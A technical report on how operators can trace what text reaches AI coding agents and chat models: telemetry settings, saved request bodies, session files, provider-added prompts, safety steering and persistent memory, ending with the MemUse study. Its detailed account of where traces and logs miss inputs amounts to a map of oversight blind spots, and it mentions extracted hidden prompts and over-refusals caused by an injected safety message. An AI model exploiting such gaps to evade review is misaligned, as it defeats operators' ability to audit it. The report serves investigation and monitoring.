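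These attributes are outside the stable span format, so they can change between versions. Anthropic's list of them did not mention system reminders in September 2026 but did in November. A search for reminders that works on one version might find nothing on another, and the operator could wrongly conclude that the run had none.

Detailed tracing is also harder to turn on. For interactive terminal sessions, Anthropic has to put the user's organization on an allowlist, though non-interactive runs and the Agent SDK don't need this. The mode sends logs and traces to a separate address. Anthropic advises against using it in production because it exports so much data, so production runs, which people are most likely to investigate later, will usually lack detailed traces.

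Claude Code records the complete system prompt in its own event, which also requires both detailed tracing and prompt logging. It sends the event the first time a session uses a given system prompt, and again after compaction. The default limit is 60 KB, about three times the size *Prompt Assembly Pipeline* reported for the main agent's prompt, so truncation should be rare.

Claude Code does not repeat the event for every call, so a reader has to work out which prompt applied to which call. In the follow-up to the auth task, the main agent starts a subagent and later resumes its own work. If Claude Code logs the subagent's prompt as a new one, that prompt's event would be the latest when the main agent makes its next call, even though the main agent is still using the earlier prompt.

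The attribute "user_system_prompt" has a confusing name. It contains only text that a developer supplied through the Agent SDK or a launch option, not Anthropic's built-in instructions, so it may hold a single sentence even when the whole system prompt is longer.

### Request bodies

The setting `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` exports the whole request for each model call, except Claude's reasoning, which Claude Code always redacts. It is the only one of these settings that shows the rest of the input as Claude Code sent it, with the messages in order and in their original roles. If Claude Code retries a failed request, each attempt has its own record.

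The setting has two modes. In inline mode, Claude Code puts the body in a log event and truncates it at 60 KB by default. In file mode, it writes the complete body to a directory and puts the file's path in the event. Anthropic tells operators to collect that directory separately. Operators who collect only the events will have the path but not the body, which may still be on a developer's laptop.

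The 60 KB limit matters much more here than for the system prompt. *Claude Code Adapter*, from the open-source monitoring project Apache SkyWalking, describes two captures with version 2.1.260. In the longer one, 15 requests and their responses came to about 1.74 MB, an average of 116 KB per pair. Responses are usually much shorter than requests, so inline mode would probably have truncated many of these requests.

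In the captured files, the messages came before the system prompt and the tool definitions. If inline mode uses the same order and cuts off the end, the system prompt is among the first parts lost as a conversation grows. An operator who wants the system prompt should therefore use file mode or raise the limit. The event does indicate that Claude Code truncated the body, and it gives the original length.

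Complete files take up more space because each request repeats the conversation so far. In both captures, the bodies were about 2.6 times the size of the session transcripts. They can also contain everything private in the conversation. Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's own settings files, so a downloaded repository can't turn on the recording.

Anthropic's documentation mentions no allowlist for request bodies, so a user in an interactive session may be able to save the complete request even when detailed tracing, which records less, is unavailable.

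The table assumes that the operator has turned on the relevant content settings for detailed tracing and uses file mode for request bodies.

| Injected text | Default spans | Detailed tracing | Request bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Preview in spans; full text in a separate event, up to 60 KB by default | Yes |
| Reminder | No | Yes, but outside the stable format | Yes |
| Retrieved document | Approximate size of the tool result | Yes, if it arrives as a tool result | Yes |
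| Memory entry | No | Only as part of the system prompt or other new context | Yes |
| Provider instruction | No | No | No |

### Session files

Claude Code and Codex save session files without any telemetry setup, so an investigator may have only these files. Claude Code has changed what it stores in them. Zechner (2025), a software developer, found that Claude Code's files lacked the system prompt and tool definitions. They also omitted its calls to Haiku, a smaller model that it used for jobs such as writing the messages users see while they wait.

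Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) introduces AI Sessionizer, a program that reconstructs sessions from these files. To build it, the developers examined nearly 3,000 files on one machine. Files from Claude Code versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.251 contained no system prompts or tool definitions. In a later sample of 44 sessions, 42 contained snapshots of the system prompt. Those 42 sessions came from versions 2.1.259 to 2.1.286, and half of the snapshots also had tool definitions. The later sample came from Claude Code's VS Code extension, so it is unclear whether the terminal program saves the same snapshots.

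Transcripts keep only part of the reminders. Claude Code saves much of the information behind them as "attachment" records, but the model receives a finished block of text that may not be in the transcript. Apache SkyWalking compared transcripts with captured requests and found that the transcripts omitted an 8,338-character reminder at the start of the first user message. The reminder contained the instruction file, the user's email address and the date. Attachments preserved between 88.8% and 98.7% of the underlying data, but not its order or the wording around it.

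A transcript may not show which role a reminder had. SkyWalking reports that Claude Code sent attachments in two ways on one machine on a single day. In some requests they were separate blocks of user text before the prompt, and in others they were merged into a system message after it. The choice depended on a beta feature that the transcript does not record, so two identical-looking transcripts could come from runs in which the same text had different authority.

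When a user types a message while Claude is working, Claude Code stores it as an attachment. In one count, a third of all messages from people existed only in that form, and a reader who discards every attachment as harness text would lose them. Automatic notifications use the same attachment type, so the type alone doesn't show whether a person wrote the text.

Transcripts can also contain more than the model received. For some long command outputs, Claude Code saved a copy about 28 KB longer than the version in the conversation. An investigator who finds a warning near the end of the longer copy cannot assume that Claude read it.

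Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. On the machine that SkyWalking examined, 330 of the 345 sessions listed in the prompt history no longer had a transcript.

Codex's session files contain at least some of its injected text. *Codex CLI Session History* (Vaughan, 2026) describes lines for the session's details, each turn's settings, and the messages and tool calls. A December 2025 example in lin-guanguo's *codex session file schema* also has an "instructions" field that begins with a project's development guidelines. An outside program that reads these files, *gate4agent 0.2.22* (Docs.rs), skips context injected by Codex to find the first real user message, which suggests that the two are stored together.

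The code in Docs.rs' *memorph 0.1.7* has a place for Codex's base instructions, so some versions of Codex probably save those too. A saved copy would be especially useful when a user has replaced the instructions through Codex's settings, an option Bolin describes, because the public repository has only the built-in text.

Codex's records of the working environment have been less reliable. Vaughan (2026), in *World State Persistence*, reports that Codex used to rebuild this information from saved items when a user resumed a session, and could drop or duplicate changes. In June 2026, OpenAI switched to saving snapshots. SkyWalking's comparison with captured requests covered only Claude Code, so it is less clear how closely Codex's files match what Codex sends.

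### Tracers that wrap the client

Developers who write their own harness can record model calls from inside the program with a tracing library that wraps the provider's client, the code that sends requests to the API. When the harness calls the client, the library copies the arguments into a span and passes the call on.

LiteLLM, which gives developers one interface to many providers, has tracing of this kind. LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1* says one line of code turns on logging, but LiteLLM creates the span for the raw provider request and response only when content capture is on. With content capture on, the tracer should record system prompts and reminders, because the harness includes them in the call. For example, a wrapper around OPENDEV's client could record OPENDEV's reminders even without a separate field for them.

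A tracer that wraps a model client records only the calls made through that client. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* explains that the Agent SDK starts Claude Code as a separate process, which makes the model calls. A wrapper around the Anthropic client in the developer's own application misses those calls. To record them, the developer has to use Claude Code's telemetry settings or a recorder outside both programs.

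Some tracing products use Claude Code's hooks instead of wrapping a client. *Claude Code Tracing* (npatta01, 2026) describes a plugin that sends spans to Phoenix, a trace viewer. Its tool spans include inputs and outputs. Its model-call spans include model metadata and token counts, but the plugin does not capture raw requests. Spans from a client wrapper can look similar but contain much more, because OpenInference, a common span format, has an attribute for input messages, according to the monitoring company Future AGI. An operator should therefore check how a product collects its spans before treating a "model call" span as a record of the input.

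### What a complete request body lacks

Even in file mode, the saved body omits Claude's earlier reasoning. SkyWalking found that there was rarely any readable reasoning to redact, because Claude Code usually asks Anthropic not to return it. Anthropic instead returns a signature, which, like Codex's encrypted reasoning, operators cannot read.

It can also be hard to tell which agent sent a request. The request bodies that SkyWalking captured had no agent identifier, and a subagent's requests carried the parent's session identifier. The log event for each request records which part of Claude Code issued it, so operators need to keep the events as well as the files.

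The bodies also had no field for the source of each piece of text. A reader can see a reminder word for word and not know which version of a file it came from, or which hook or feature flag caused Claude Code to add it.

The bodies also lack whatever Anthropic adds after Claude Code sends them.

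## What do model providers add after the request is sent?

After a harness sends a request, the provider can add text on its own servers before the model processes the request. Unlike text the harness adds, this text never passes through the operator's machines, so records made there cannot contain it.

Operators can still find out about some of these additions. Providers document a few, and the input token count in a response may be higher than the request can account for. A model may also quote the added text, or state something it could only have learned from its input, such as today's date. All of this evidence is weaker than a record, because documentation can be out of date, a token count gives the length of the text but not its wording, and models sometimes invent a system prompt when asked for one.

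A provider could also keep the record itself. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced a beta feature in October that exports trace spans from the API as well as from the developer's own program. The announcement does not mention the text that Anthropic adds to requests, so these spans may not include it.

### OpenAI's sentence about October 2023

In 2024 a developer used the API to send GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a single system message asking it to repeat that message over and over. The model instead repeated "You are trained on data up to October 2023", which the developer had not sent. Others reproduced the result in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*. One of them, vb (2024), reported it to the company in September as a probable bug.

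An OpenAI staff member replied that the company added the sentence on purpose. Without it, GPT-4o mini lacked information about its knowledge cutoff and was more likely to make mistakes about the past year's events. OpenAI could have asked developers to add a similar sentence themselves, but some would never have read the instructions. The staff member called such changes rare, admitted that OpenAI should have documented this one, and offered to suggest a page listing them all.

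The reply confirmed the practice only for GPT-4o mini. Developers in the thread also got the sentence from the larger GPT-4o.

An operator would not have detected the added sentence by comparing expected and reported token counts, even on every call. In one test, the developer sent a four-token system message. The developer's tool calculated an input of 11 tokens, including the usual formatting tokens, and OpenAI's response also reported 11. The added sentence is 12 tokens long, so OpenAI's count must have left it out.

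The sentence had the most influence when the developer's own message was short. When that message was almost empty, the model replied by confirming that its knowledge ended in October 2023 and offering to help. A model that a developer had fine-tuned for a particular job gave a similar reply. The staff member suggested putting the real instructions in a second system message but had not tested this.

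### The longer message to GPT-5

A year later, OpenAI was giving GPT-5 more than a cutoff date. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025), a software developer, describes asking the model for the current date through the API and getting the correct answer, 15 August 2025. The model could not have learned the current date in training, so the date had to be in the input. When Willison added a system prompt telling GPT-5 to speak French, it gave the same date in French, which showed that a developer's system prompt did not replace OpenAI's text.

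The rest of the message is less certain. Willison published a version that another user, Tommy Hughes, had gotten GPT-5 to output. It contained the date, a statement that the model was an assistant accessed through an API, and a default "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not extract the same text, but when he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting, it answered about 3 out of 10. His question included the word but not the number, so the match is fairly good evidence that this line was real.

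A forum post headed *TO OPENAI* quoted an overlapping message with the same date. This version also included a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 and an instruction to avoid heavy formatting, such as Markdown (a simple notation for headings, bold text and code blocks) and tables, unless someone explicitly asked for it. The stated reason was that a program might have to process the output or an app might be unable to display the formatting.

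A developer unaware of this message could easily blame its effects on the model. One person in the thread complained that GPT-5 would not produce code blocks without a specific system prompt. The instruction about Markdown may explain that, though the developer did not test it.

The post's author also objected to the other lines. A stated cutoff could make the model reject newer facts that the application had retrieved for it, and a UTC date would be wrong for some customers in other time zones. The author also complained that OpenAI's file search tool described documents as uploaded by the user, even when the developer had supplied them. If so, OpenAI's text gave the model the wrong source for those documents, and nothing in the developer's request would show that.

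The date also affects caching. It comes near the start of the input, so when it changes at midnight UTC, the provider can't reuse the stored computation for anything after it. The author raised the caching problem, but the date change also matters to anyone reading a trace. If OpenAI dates each request separately, an agent that works past midnight UTC gets one date in its early calls and another in its later ones, and the request bodies would not show the change.

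### The dispute over the date

A developer who wants a different date can put one in the system prompt, but the model then has two dates and must choose between them. OpenAI's ranking of roles favors OpenAI's date, because GPT-5 treats a developer's system prompt as coming from the lower-ranked developer role. In the text that Hughes extracted, the verbosity line came with an instruction to defer to developers and users, but the date line had no such instruction.

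In February 2026, a date that OpenAI added to the prompt caused trouble for a developer who was testing a scheduling agent. The test gave the agent search results from a fixed day and asked it to choose the best next date for something, so the model had to treat that day as the current date. The developer describes a simplified version of the problem in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, in which four models were told to act as though the date were 6 February 2026 and then asked to state the date.

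GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models answered 6 February. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, the actual date, and explained that it had followed a system message that conflicted with the developer's instruction. The developer posted only one answer per model, so the results don't show how often each model would give either date.

If OpenAI adds the current date to a request, an investigator who saves the request body and sends it again a week later will not give the model the same input. The developer asked OpenAI for a way to turn the date off or, preferably, replace it, so that a test could exactly match the input in real use.

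A reply in the same thread quoted what it presented as the hidden message for GPT-5.2. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI had rewritten the text since August 2025. The new version allowed Markdown when needed, banned emojis unless someone asked for them, and told the model not to open with phrases such as "Great question". The model was to follow these defaults unless users or developers explicitly overrode them. A leaked copy of the message for one model therefore does not reliably show what another received.

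The hidden message may also have contained errors. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024 and cited its system prompt, while OpenAI's documentation listed 31 August 2025. Someone who promised to raise it with "the team" reproduced the answer and thought a system prompt from the platform might be the cause. Another user got GPT-5.4 to report news from as late as June 2025 without searching the web, which suggests that its training data extended past June 2024.

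In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a user suspected that OpenAI had secretly replaced GPT-5.5 with an older model, because the model claimed a June 2024 cutoff. A reply pointed out that a system prompt might contain that date. We can't tell which explanation is right from the complaint alone, because a wrong date in the hidden text could produce the same answer as a different model.

OpenAI has since documented part of the practice in *Using GPT-5.5*, which advises developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has the date in UTC. It recommends adding a date only when an application needs a different one, such as the user's local date. The guide does not explain how the UTC date reaches the model, or which date the model should use if the one in the prompt conflicts with it.

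The conflict came up again in August 2026, this time with OpenAI's web search tool. *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* reports a test of GPT-5.6 Luna in Bogotá at about 10:40 p.m. on 13 August, when it was already 14 August in UTC. The system message gave the local date and time, and the user message asked for today's date.

Without any tools, the model answered 13 August, and OpenAI reported 61 input tokens. When the author attached the web search tool and asked again, the model answered 14 August without running a search, and the input count rose to 4,497 tokens. The author then asked whether the input contained another date, and the model quoted a sentence giving 14 August. That sentence was not in the request.

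The jump of 4,436 tokens is much stronger evidence than the quotation alone. The developer had added only the tool's name and a setting or two, so almost all the extra text must have come from OpenAI. The author tried seven changes, including firmer instructions, a reminder after the user's message and a time zone in the tool's settings. The model still gave the UTC date every time.

The test without tools suggests that something had changed since GPT-5. OpenAI may have stopped adding a date to plain requests for this model, or the model may have followed the developer's date over OpenAI's. The count of 61 tokens leaves little room for a hidden message, but OpenAI's count for GPT-4o mini had left out the added sentence, so this count may have left one out too.

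OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, its guidance for the newer GPT-6 family, also leaves open whether OpenAI adds the current date or a hidden system message, because it mentions neither. Developers can test a particular model by asking it for the date, with and without tools, but the answer may change when OpenAI updates its servers. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises some openness about system messages, but only for consumer products such as ChatGPT, not for the API.

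### Anthropic's tool-use prompt

Anthropic documents more of what it adds to API requests. It publishes the length of the system prompt it adds when a request includes tools, because customers pay for those tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the prompt is 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, it is 496 tokens, or 588 if the developer forces the model to use a tool. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject requests that force tool use, so each has only one figure.

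If the auth task ran on Opus 5.5, each of its nine calls would contain this prompt. It is 286 tokens long, more than six times the length of the user's request about the 401 error. The provider adds it only to requests with tools, so adding even one tool to a harness changes the model's instructions as well as its abilities.

Anthropic has disclosed these counts since at least the Claude 3 models, for which its *Tool use pricing and tokens* listed 395 tokens for Opus, 159 for Sonnet and 264 for Haiku.

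The documented size of the prompt a provider adds can also change for a single model. An older Anthropic table listed 346 tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 when the model could choose whether to use a tool, and 313 when the developer forced it to. The current figures are 313 and 315. Anthropic may have changed the prompt or corrected the table. A saved request would look the same in either case, so an investigator reconstructing an old input needs the documentation from that time.

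Anthropic's ready-made tools add much more text. A developer who wants Claude to operate a computer can declare a toolset by name, `computer_toolset_20260801`, instead of defining every action. Declaring it adds about 4,500 tokens to the input, including the tool-use prompt. The equivalent toolset for web browsers adds about 6,600. As with OpenAI's web search tool, the request body contains only a short entry for the several thousand tokens the model receives.

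The date in the toolset's name identifies the version that the developer requested. The settings also affect how much text the model receives. Disabling the zoom function removes about 410 tokens from the computer toolset, and enabling all four optional browser tools adds about 880 to the browser toolset. A reader who knows the name and settings should be able to estimate the length of the text, even if they can't recover the wording.

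### Notices about the token budget

Some Claude models also receive notices of how much of their context window is left. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Anthropic's API adds the window's size to the system prompt on every request to these models, and adds an update after each tool call. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives this example of an update: "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining".

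Anthropic adds these notices so that a model can plan a long task around the space left in its context window. The developer neither turns them on nor sends them. If an agent cuts a task short because it is running out of space, a log of request bodies will not include the figure the agent relied on. A reader can still estimate that figure from the token count in the response and the window size Anthropic publishes for each model.

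Whether a model gets the notices depends on its version:

| Model line | Receives the notices | Does not receive them |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
| Haiku | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
| Opus | None listed | Opus 4.7 and later |
| Fable | None listed | Fable 5 and 5.1 |

Moving the auth task from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 therefore removes eight updates as well as changing the model, even if the harness sends exactly the same text both times. If the two agents pace their work differently, the updates may be one cause, but comparing the request bodies would not reveal it.

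On the newer models, developers can set an explicit budget with a separate beta feature. A harness can also write its own notice, which would appear in the request body.

### Safety reminders in Claude's apps

Providers also add text for safety reasons. The clearest account of this covers Claude's website and mobile apps, where Anthropic both writes the software and runs the model. Outside operators have no request body to save there, and users normally see only the conversation.

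Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean-language page with the prompt in English, gives the app prompt from 1 September. Anthropic tells Claude in this prompt that it may send reminders or warnings when a classifier fires or another condition is met. A classifier here is an automated check that looks for a particular kind of content or misuse. The prompt names six messages:

- `image_reminder`
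- `cyber_warning`
- `system_warning`
- `ethics_reminder`
- `ip_reminder`
- `long_conversation_reminder`

The names suggest what most of them are about, but Anthropic does not give their wording or say which trigger goes with each one. The app's `system_warning` may also differ from the API tag of the same name, which is used for token updates, because Fable 5.1 does not get those updates through the API.

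Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions as a conversation grows. In the 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic wrote that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". Bui added reminders to OPENDEV because of the same problem.

The two systems use different triggers, however. Most of OPENDEV's detectors look for a specific event, such as a failed tool call. Anthropic's reminder depends on the conversation's length, so it can appear when nothing has gone wrong. That is probably why Anthropic tells Claude to follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally. The 2025 prompts don't specify the length at which the reminder appears.

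Because the reminder is part of the user's message, Claude has to distinguish Anthropic's text from the user's. Anthropic warns Claude that users can add their own tags and claim that the contents come from Anthropic. It also promises never to send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions, so Claude can treat any such reminder as fake. The promise helps less with a reminder that tightens them, since either Anthropic or the user could have written it.

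Anthropic publishes only part of what its app adds. Its *System prompts* says that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, and that some chats with web search off use this version. Chats with web search on use other versions, which Anthropic does not publish.

Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, also found that the published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned the tool Claude can use to end an abusive conversation, although Claude could still describe detailed rules for using it. Claude told Willison that the app adds separate blocks after the core prompt for features such as memory, web search and ending conversations. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence by itself, but Claude had rules that were missing from the published text, and Anthropic confirms that it uses unpublished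 versions.

Anthropic's safeguards can also change which model answers. In a section on safeguards and routing in its app prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model that the user may have selected Claude Fable 5 and that the query was redirected. In that case, the user's selection would not identify the model that answered, regardless of what text the app had added.

### Safety instructions on the API

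Anthropic says its published app prompts and their updates do not apply to the API, so an operator who uses Claude through the API can't assume that the input includes the long-conversation reminder. This statement covers only those prompts and doesn't rule out Anthropic adding safety instructions to API requests.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a practice called response steering. Classifiers, which are Claude models with special instructions or training, check conversations as they happen. If one detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering. The stated purpose is to prevent harmful output without waiting for someone to review the account.

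Anthropic does not specify whether response steering applies to its apps, the API or both. In the same article, it says that another measure, which compares uploaded images with known child abuse material, runs on its own products. It states no similar limit for steering, which is weak evidence that steering may also cover the API, so operators should treat this as possible.

One safety measure clearly applies to API users. When a developer uses the computer use tool, Anthropic runs extra classifiers on the screenshots to look for prompt injections. If they find a possible attack, they steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation before acting. Developers can opt out. Anthropic's description does not make clear whether the steering works by adding text.

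This measure could confuse someone reading the trace of an automated run. Suppose an agent is filling in a web form and a page contains hidden instructions. The agent stops to ask whether it should continue, although its system prompt told it to work without interruption. The request body contains the screenshot and the system prompt, but not the classifier's result. The reader might think Claude ignored the developer, when Anthropic's safeguard caused the pause.

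The table sets out where each of Anthropic's safety measures is known to apply.

| Measure | Trigger | Effect | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-conversation reminder | A long conversation | Adds text to the end of the user's message | Claude's apps |
| The other named reminders | A classifier or another condition | Sends Claude a reminder or warning | Claude's apps; unclear for the API |
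| Response steering | A classifier detects likely misuse | Adds instructions to the system prompt | Not specified |
| Screenshot checks | A possible prompt injection | Makes Claude ask for confirmation | API, unless the developer opts out |

OpenAI may also add safety text to API requests. The post *TO OPENAI* complains about a safety message that accompanied images and says it caused models to refuse legitimate requests in applications such as image editors. The post does not include the message's wording or a test of its effect, so the evidence is much weaker than for the date.

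Refusals are easier to identify than steering. Anthropic's release notes from September 2026 describe a field in API responses that gives the category of a refusal, such as "bio". An operator who saves responses can find and count these refusals. Anthropic's account of response steering does not mention a similar label. If Anthropic adds an instruction and Claude gives a more cautious answer, the operator's log may contain only the original request and that answer.

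## How does persistent memory enter a run, and what record does it leave?

A memory entry usually comes from a store that the user or operator can open, unlike text that a provider adds on its own servers. The memory used in a run can still be hard to reconstruct, because stores change between sessions and traces do not separately record some of the entries that reach the model.

A delivery occurs each time a memory entry goes into a model's input. The host (the harness or another program around the model) can insert entries on its own schedule, or the agent can request them by calling a tool. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) calls these host-scheduled and agent-directed delivery. Only an agent's request reliably leaves a tool call in the trace. An entry that the host inserts is just text in the input, so a reader can find it only in a record that includes the input.

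### Memory in coding agents

Claude Code uses both routes. By default, Claude keeps notes as it works, for example on the user's preferences and on decisions it could not learn from the code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each note has its own file, and an index named MEMORY.md has one line per note. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first (the 680-token item in the auth task). It does not load the individual notes, which Claude opens with its ordinary file tools when it needs them.

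Suppose a user once told Claude that the project's tests need a local Redis database, and Claude's memory contains a note of this. If Claude opens the note in a later session, the trace contains a file read, and the file's path shows that it came from memory. But the note's line in the memory index may already mention Redis. Claude could then start the database without opening the note, and the trace would show it starting a program that nothing earlier in the trace had mentioned.

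The index on disk can also be longer than the part Claude received. If Claude writes past the limit, the write succeeds, but Claude Code returns an error with an instruction to shorten the file. Until Claude shortens it, a note listed past the limit, for example on line 230, is in the store, but the next session does not receive its index line.

In Codex, memory is off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a setting that controls whether Codex injects memories into future sessions. Users can also choose this for a single conversation, so the setting alone does not show whether a particular run received memories. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Memories* that Codex puts a summary of up to about 5,000 tokens into the system prompt. At full length, that summary would be longer than Claude Code's whole system prompt in the auth task.

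Memory can also enter after the harness has sent its request. The open-source system TencentDB Agent Memory routes requests through a proxy, a program between the harness and the provider. The proxy adds three blocks to every model call: general working principles, an index of documents about recurring problems, and a catalog of procedures learned from earlier tasks. If the harness saves the request body before the proxy changes it, the saved copy lacks these blocks. An operator who controls the proxy can capture them by recording requests as they leave it.

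The agent can open the listed documents and procedures with shell commands. These commands appear as tool calls, but a reader who looks only for a tool with "memory" in its name will miss them.

### Memory in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, the user's files, and connected apps such as Gmail. Saved memories are details that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that it saved on its own. ChatGPT can also derive information from the user's chat history, and that information can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful.

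OpenAI says ChatGPT searches the history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve a response. OpenAI does not specify whether the app inserts this context or the model requests it. The effect is sometimes visible in another step. For example, ChatGPT may use a remembered diet or location to refine a web search, so an unexpectedly specific restaurant query could be a sign of memory.

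Users have two ways to check what ChatGPT used, and both are incomplete. A list of sources may appear below a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer. A separate memory summary outlines what ChatGPT remembers but can leave out details.

The list of sources also disappears when a user shares a conversation through a link, so people asked to explain a strange answer will see the question and the answer but not the memories that ChatGPT listed. Even knowing that the user had turned memory off doesn't rule out earlier context, because OpenAI still allows limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

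### Why today's store is not what the run received

Memory systems are supposed to change what they store. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory research, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) include merging, revising and forgetting among the basic operations. They also ask how a system can prove what it remembered and remove it when needed. These aims can conflict, because a complete history of old entries would preserve information that a user wanted deleted.

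The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, wrote entries only during conversations. A year later OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming, which builds memories from many past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version in June 2026. In its example, ChatGPT changes the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the user's trip.

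Updating memories this way improves later answers but makes earlier ones harder to explain. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for take-out that is still open, and ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore because its memory does not reflect that the trip is over. If dreaming then corrects the memory, the outdated entry that caused the mistake will be gone, and someone who investigates will find an accurate entry about a past trip.

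Some of the old text may remain for a time. The controls for saved memories can include version history, depending on the plan and platform. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, but it does not mention any way for users to obtain those logs.

According to Vaughan, Codex also rewrites its memory in the background in two stages. First, after a conversation has been idle for six hours by default, a small model turns the saved session into a detailed note and a short recap. Then another agent periodically merges the accumulated notes into the summary that future sessions receive. Codex can skip a round of note-making when the user is close to a usage limit, so the time of a session does not show when its lessons were added to memory. Two runs on consecutive days could therefore start with different summaries even if the user changed nothing.

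OpenAI tells users to treat these files as "generated state" and not to rely on editing them by hand. Users can inspect the files when something goes wrong, but they see the current version.

In Claude Code, Claude edits the notes during sessions. When the index nears its limit, Claude Code reminds Claude to merge or drop stale entries. All working copies of a repository on one machine share a memory directory, so a second session could change a note while the first is still running. *How Claude Dreams*, an unofficial account by finisky, also describes a background subagent that reviews past transcripts, merges and corrects the notes, and writes them back to disk. According to finisky, users can see this work only in the list of background tasks.

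Since version 2.1.214, Claude Code has recorded when Claude last wrote to a note, if the note begins with a block of metadata. A timestamp later than the run shows that Claude has written to the note since, but not what the note said before.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a preview feature that reorganizes memory for agents that Anthropic hosts. A model reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past session transcripts, then produces a separate, reorganized store and leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic archives a transcript of the work. The original entries can still change or be lost, because agents write to their stores during ordinary sessions and the developer can delete the original store.

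### How MemUse records a delivery

Even a saved copy of the right entry does not show whether that entry affected the agent. In November 2026 Xu and colleagues introduced MemUse, a method for following each delivered entry through a recorded run. The method requires knowing which part of the input came from memory and what text the agent received.

MemUse records requests and responses at the model's API, because a harness can insert memory into an outgoing request without saving it in its own history.

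Separate software labels each piece of memory text and supplies a "placement proof" for it. The proof contains the text's location in the request or conversation and a digest (a short code computed from the text). The recorder checks the proof against the request and links the delivery to the model call that carried it. If a proof is missing or invalid, MemUse does not judge the deliveries in that run.

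MemUse then compares the stored entry with the text in the request. The agent may have received the whole entry or only the beginning, for example if a length limit cut it off. If MemUse can't establish how much arrived, it withholds the stored version from the judge, so the judge doesn't credit the agent with knowing something it may never have received.

The judge is another language model. It can search and read the recorded run, and it rates each entry on five points:

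- whether the entry was relevant to the task
- whether the evidence supported its claims
- whether it told the agent anything new
- whether it influenced an action
- whether that action helped or harmed

The fourth rating depends on what the agent already knew. In an example that Xu and colleagues give the judge, a memory entry states that a function needs a delay between retries. The agent receives the entry at step 6 and adds the delay at step 7. If the agent had already planned the delay at step 4, the judge should not credit the memory. If it had only asked at step 4 whether a delay was needed, the influence is undetermined. If it had only printed the code at step 4, the judge should conclude that it acted on the entry. The delivery and the action are the same in all three cases, so a record of only those two could not show whether the memory influenced the agent.

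Automatic checks require the judge to read the relevant steps in full before it gives a rating. For example, it must read every step for which an entry could receive credit before it concludes that the entry had no established influence. The checks do not test whether the judge understood what it read.

### What MemUse found

Xu and colleagues tested three memory systems in four configurations on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from 12 Python projects. One agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, went through the tasks four times with each configuration, for 8,000 runs with memory, and four times without memory.

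The systems delivered memory in different ways. MemGovern gave the agent tools to search a fixed collection of "experience cards" about past software repairs and read them in full. Mem0 searched its store before each task and put up to 4,000 characters of results in the system message, where they stayed throughout the run. The agent could also search the store. One Mem0 configuration let the agent request memories from other projects, but the agent never did. TencentDB used the proxy described above.

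| Configuration | Tasks solved | Added cost per run | Relevant entries unused | Entries acted on | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | 73.4% | 8.8% | 51.3% | 112 | 84 | 10 |
| Mem0, project and shared memory | 72.7% | 37.7% | 79.7% | 121 | 86 | 2 |
| Mem0, project memory only | 72.8% | 38.1% | 77.1% | 160 | 108 | 2 |
| TencentDB | 72.7% | 293.2% | 75.1% | 321 | 143 | 2 |
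| No memory | 73.0% | | | | | |

Memory made almost no difference to how many tasks the agent solved. Every configuration came within 0.4 percentage points of the result without memory, which varied from 71.8% to 75.0% across four passes.

Most of the delivered text had no visible effect. Between 71.5% and 98.6% of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant, and the agent did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. Of the 714 entries the agent acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference. The judge could not determine the effect of the other 213.

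A trace that keeps only tool calls would miss the source of many of these effects. According to Xu and colleagues' counts for each form of delivery, the host had inserted 152 of the 421 helpful entries and 4 of the 16 harmful ones. Nearly all of the 152 came from Mem0's search before each task. In TencentDB, most of the help came from procedures that the agent opened itself, but the proxy's catalog had often led the agent to them. A trace with the tool call but not the catalog would not show why the agent chose that procedure.

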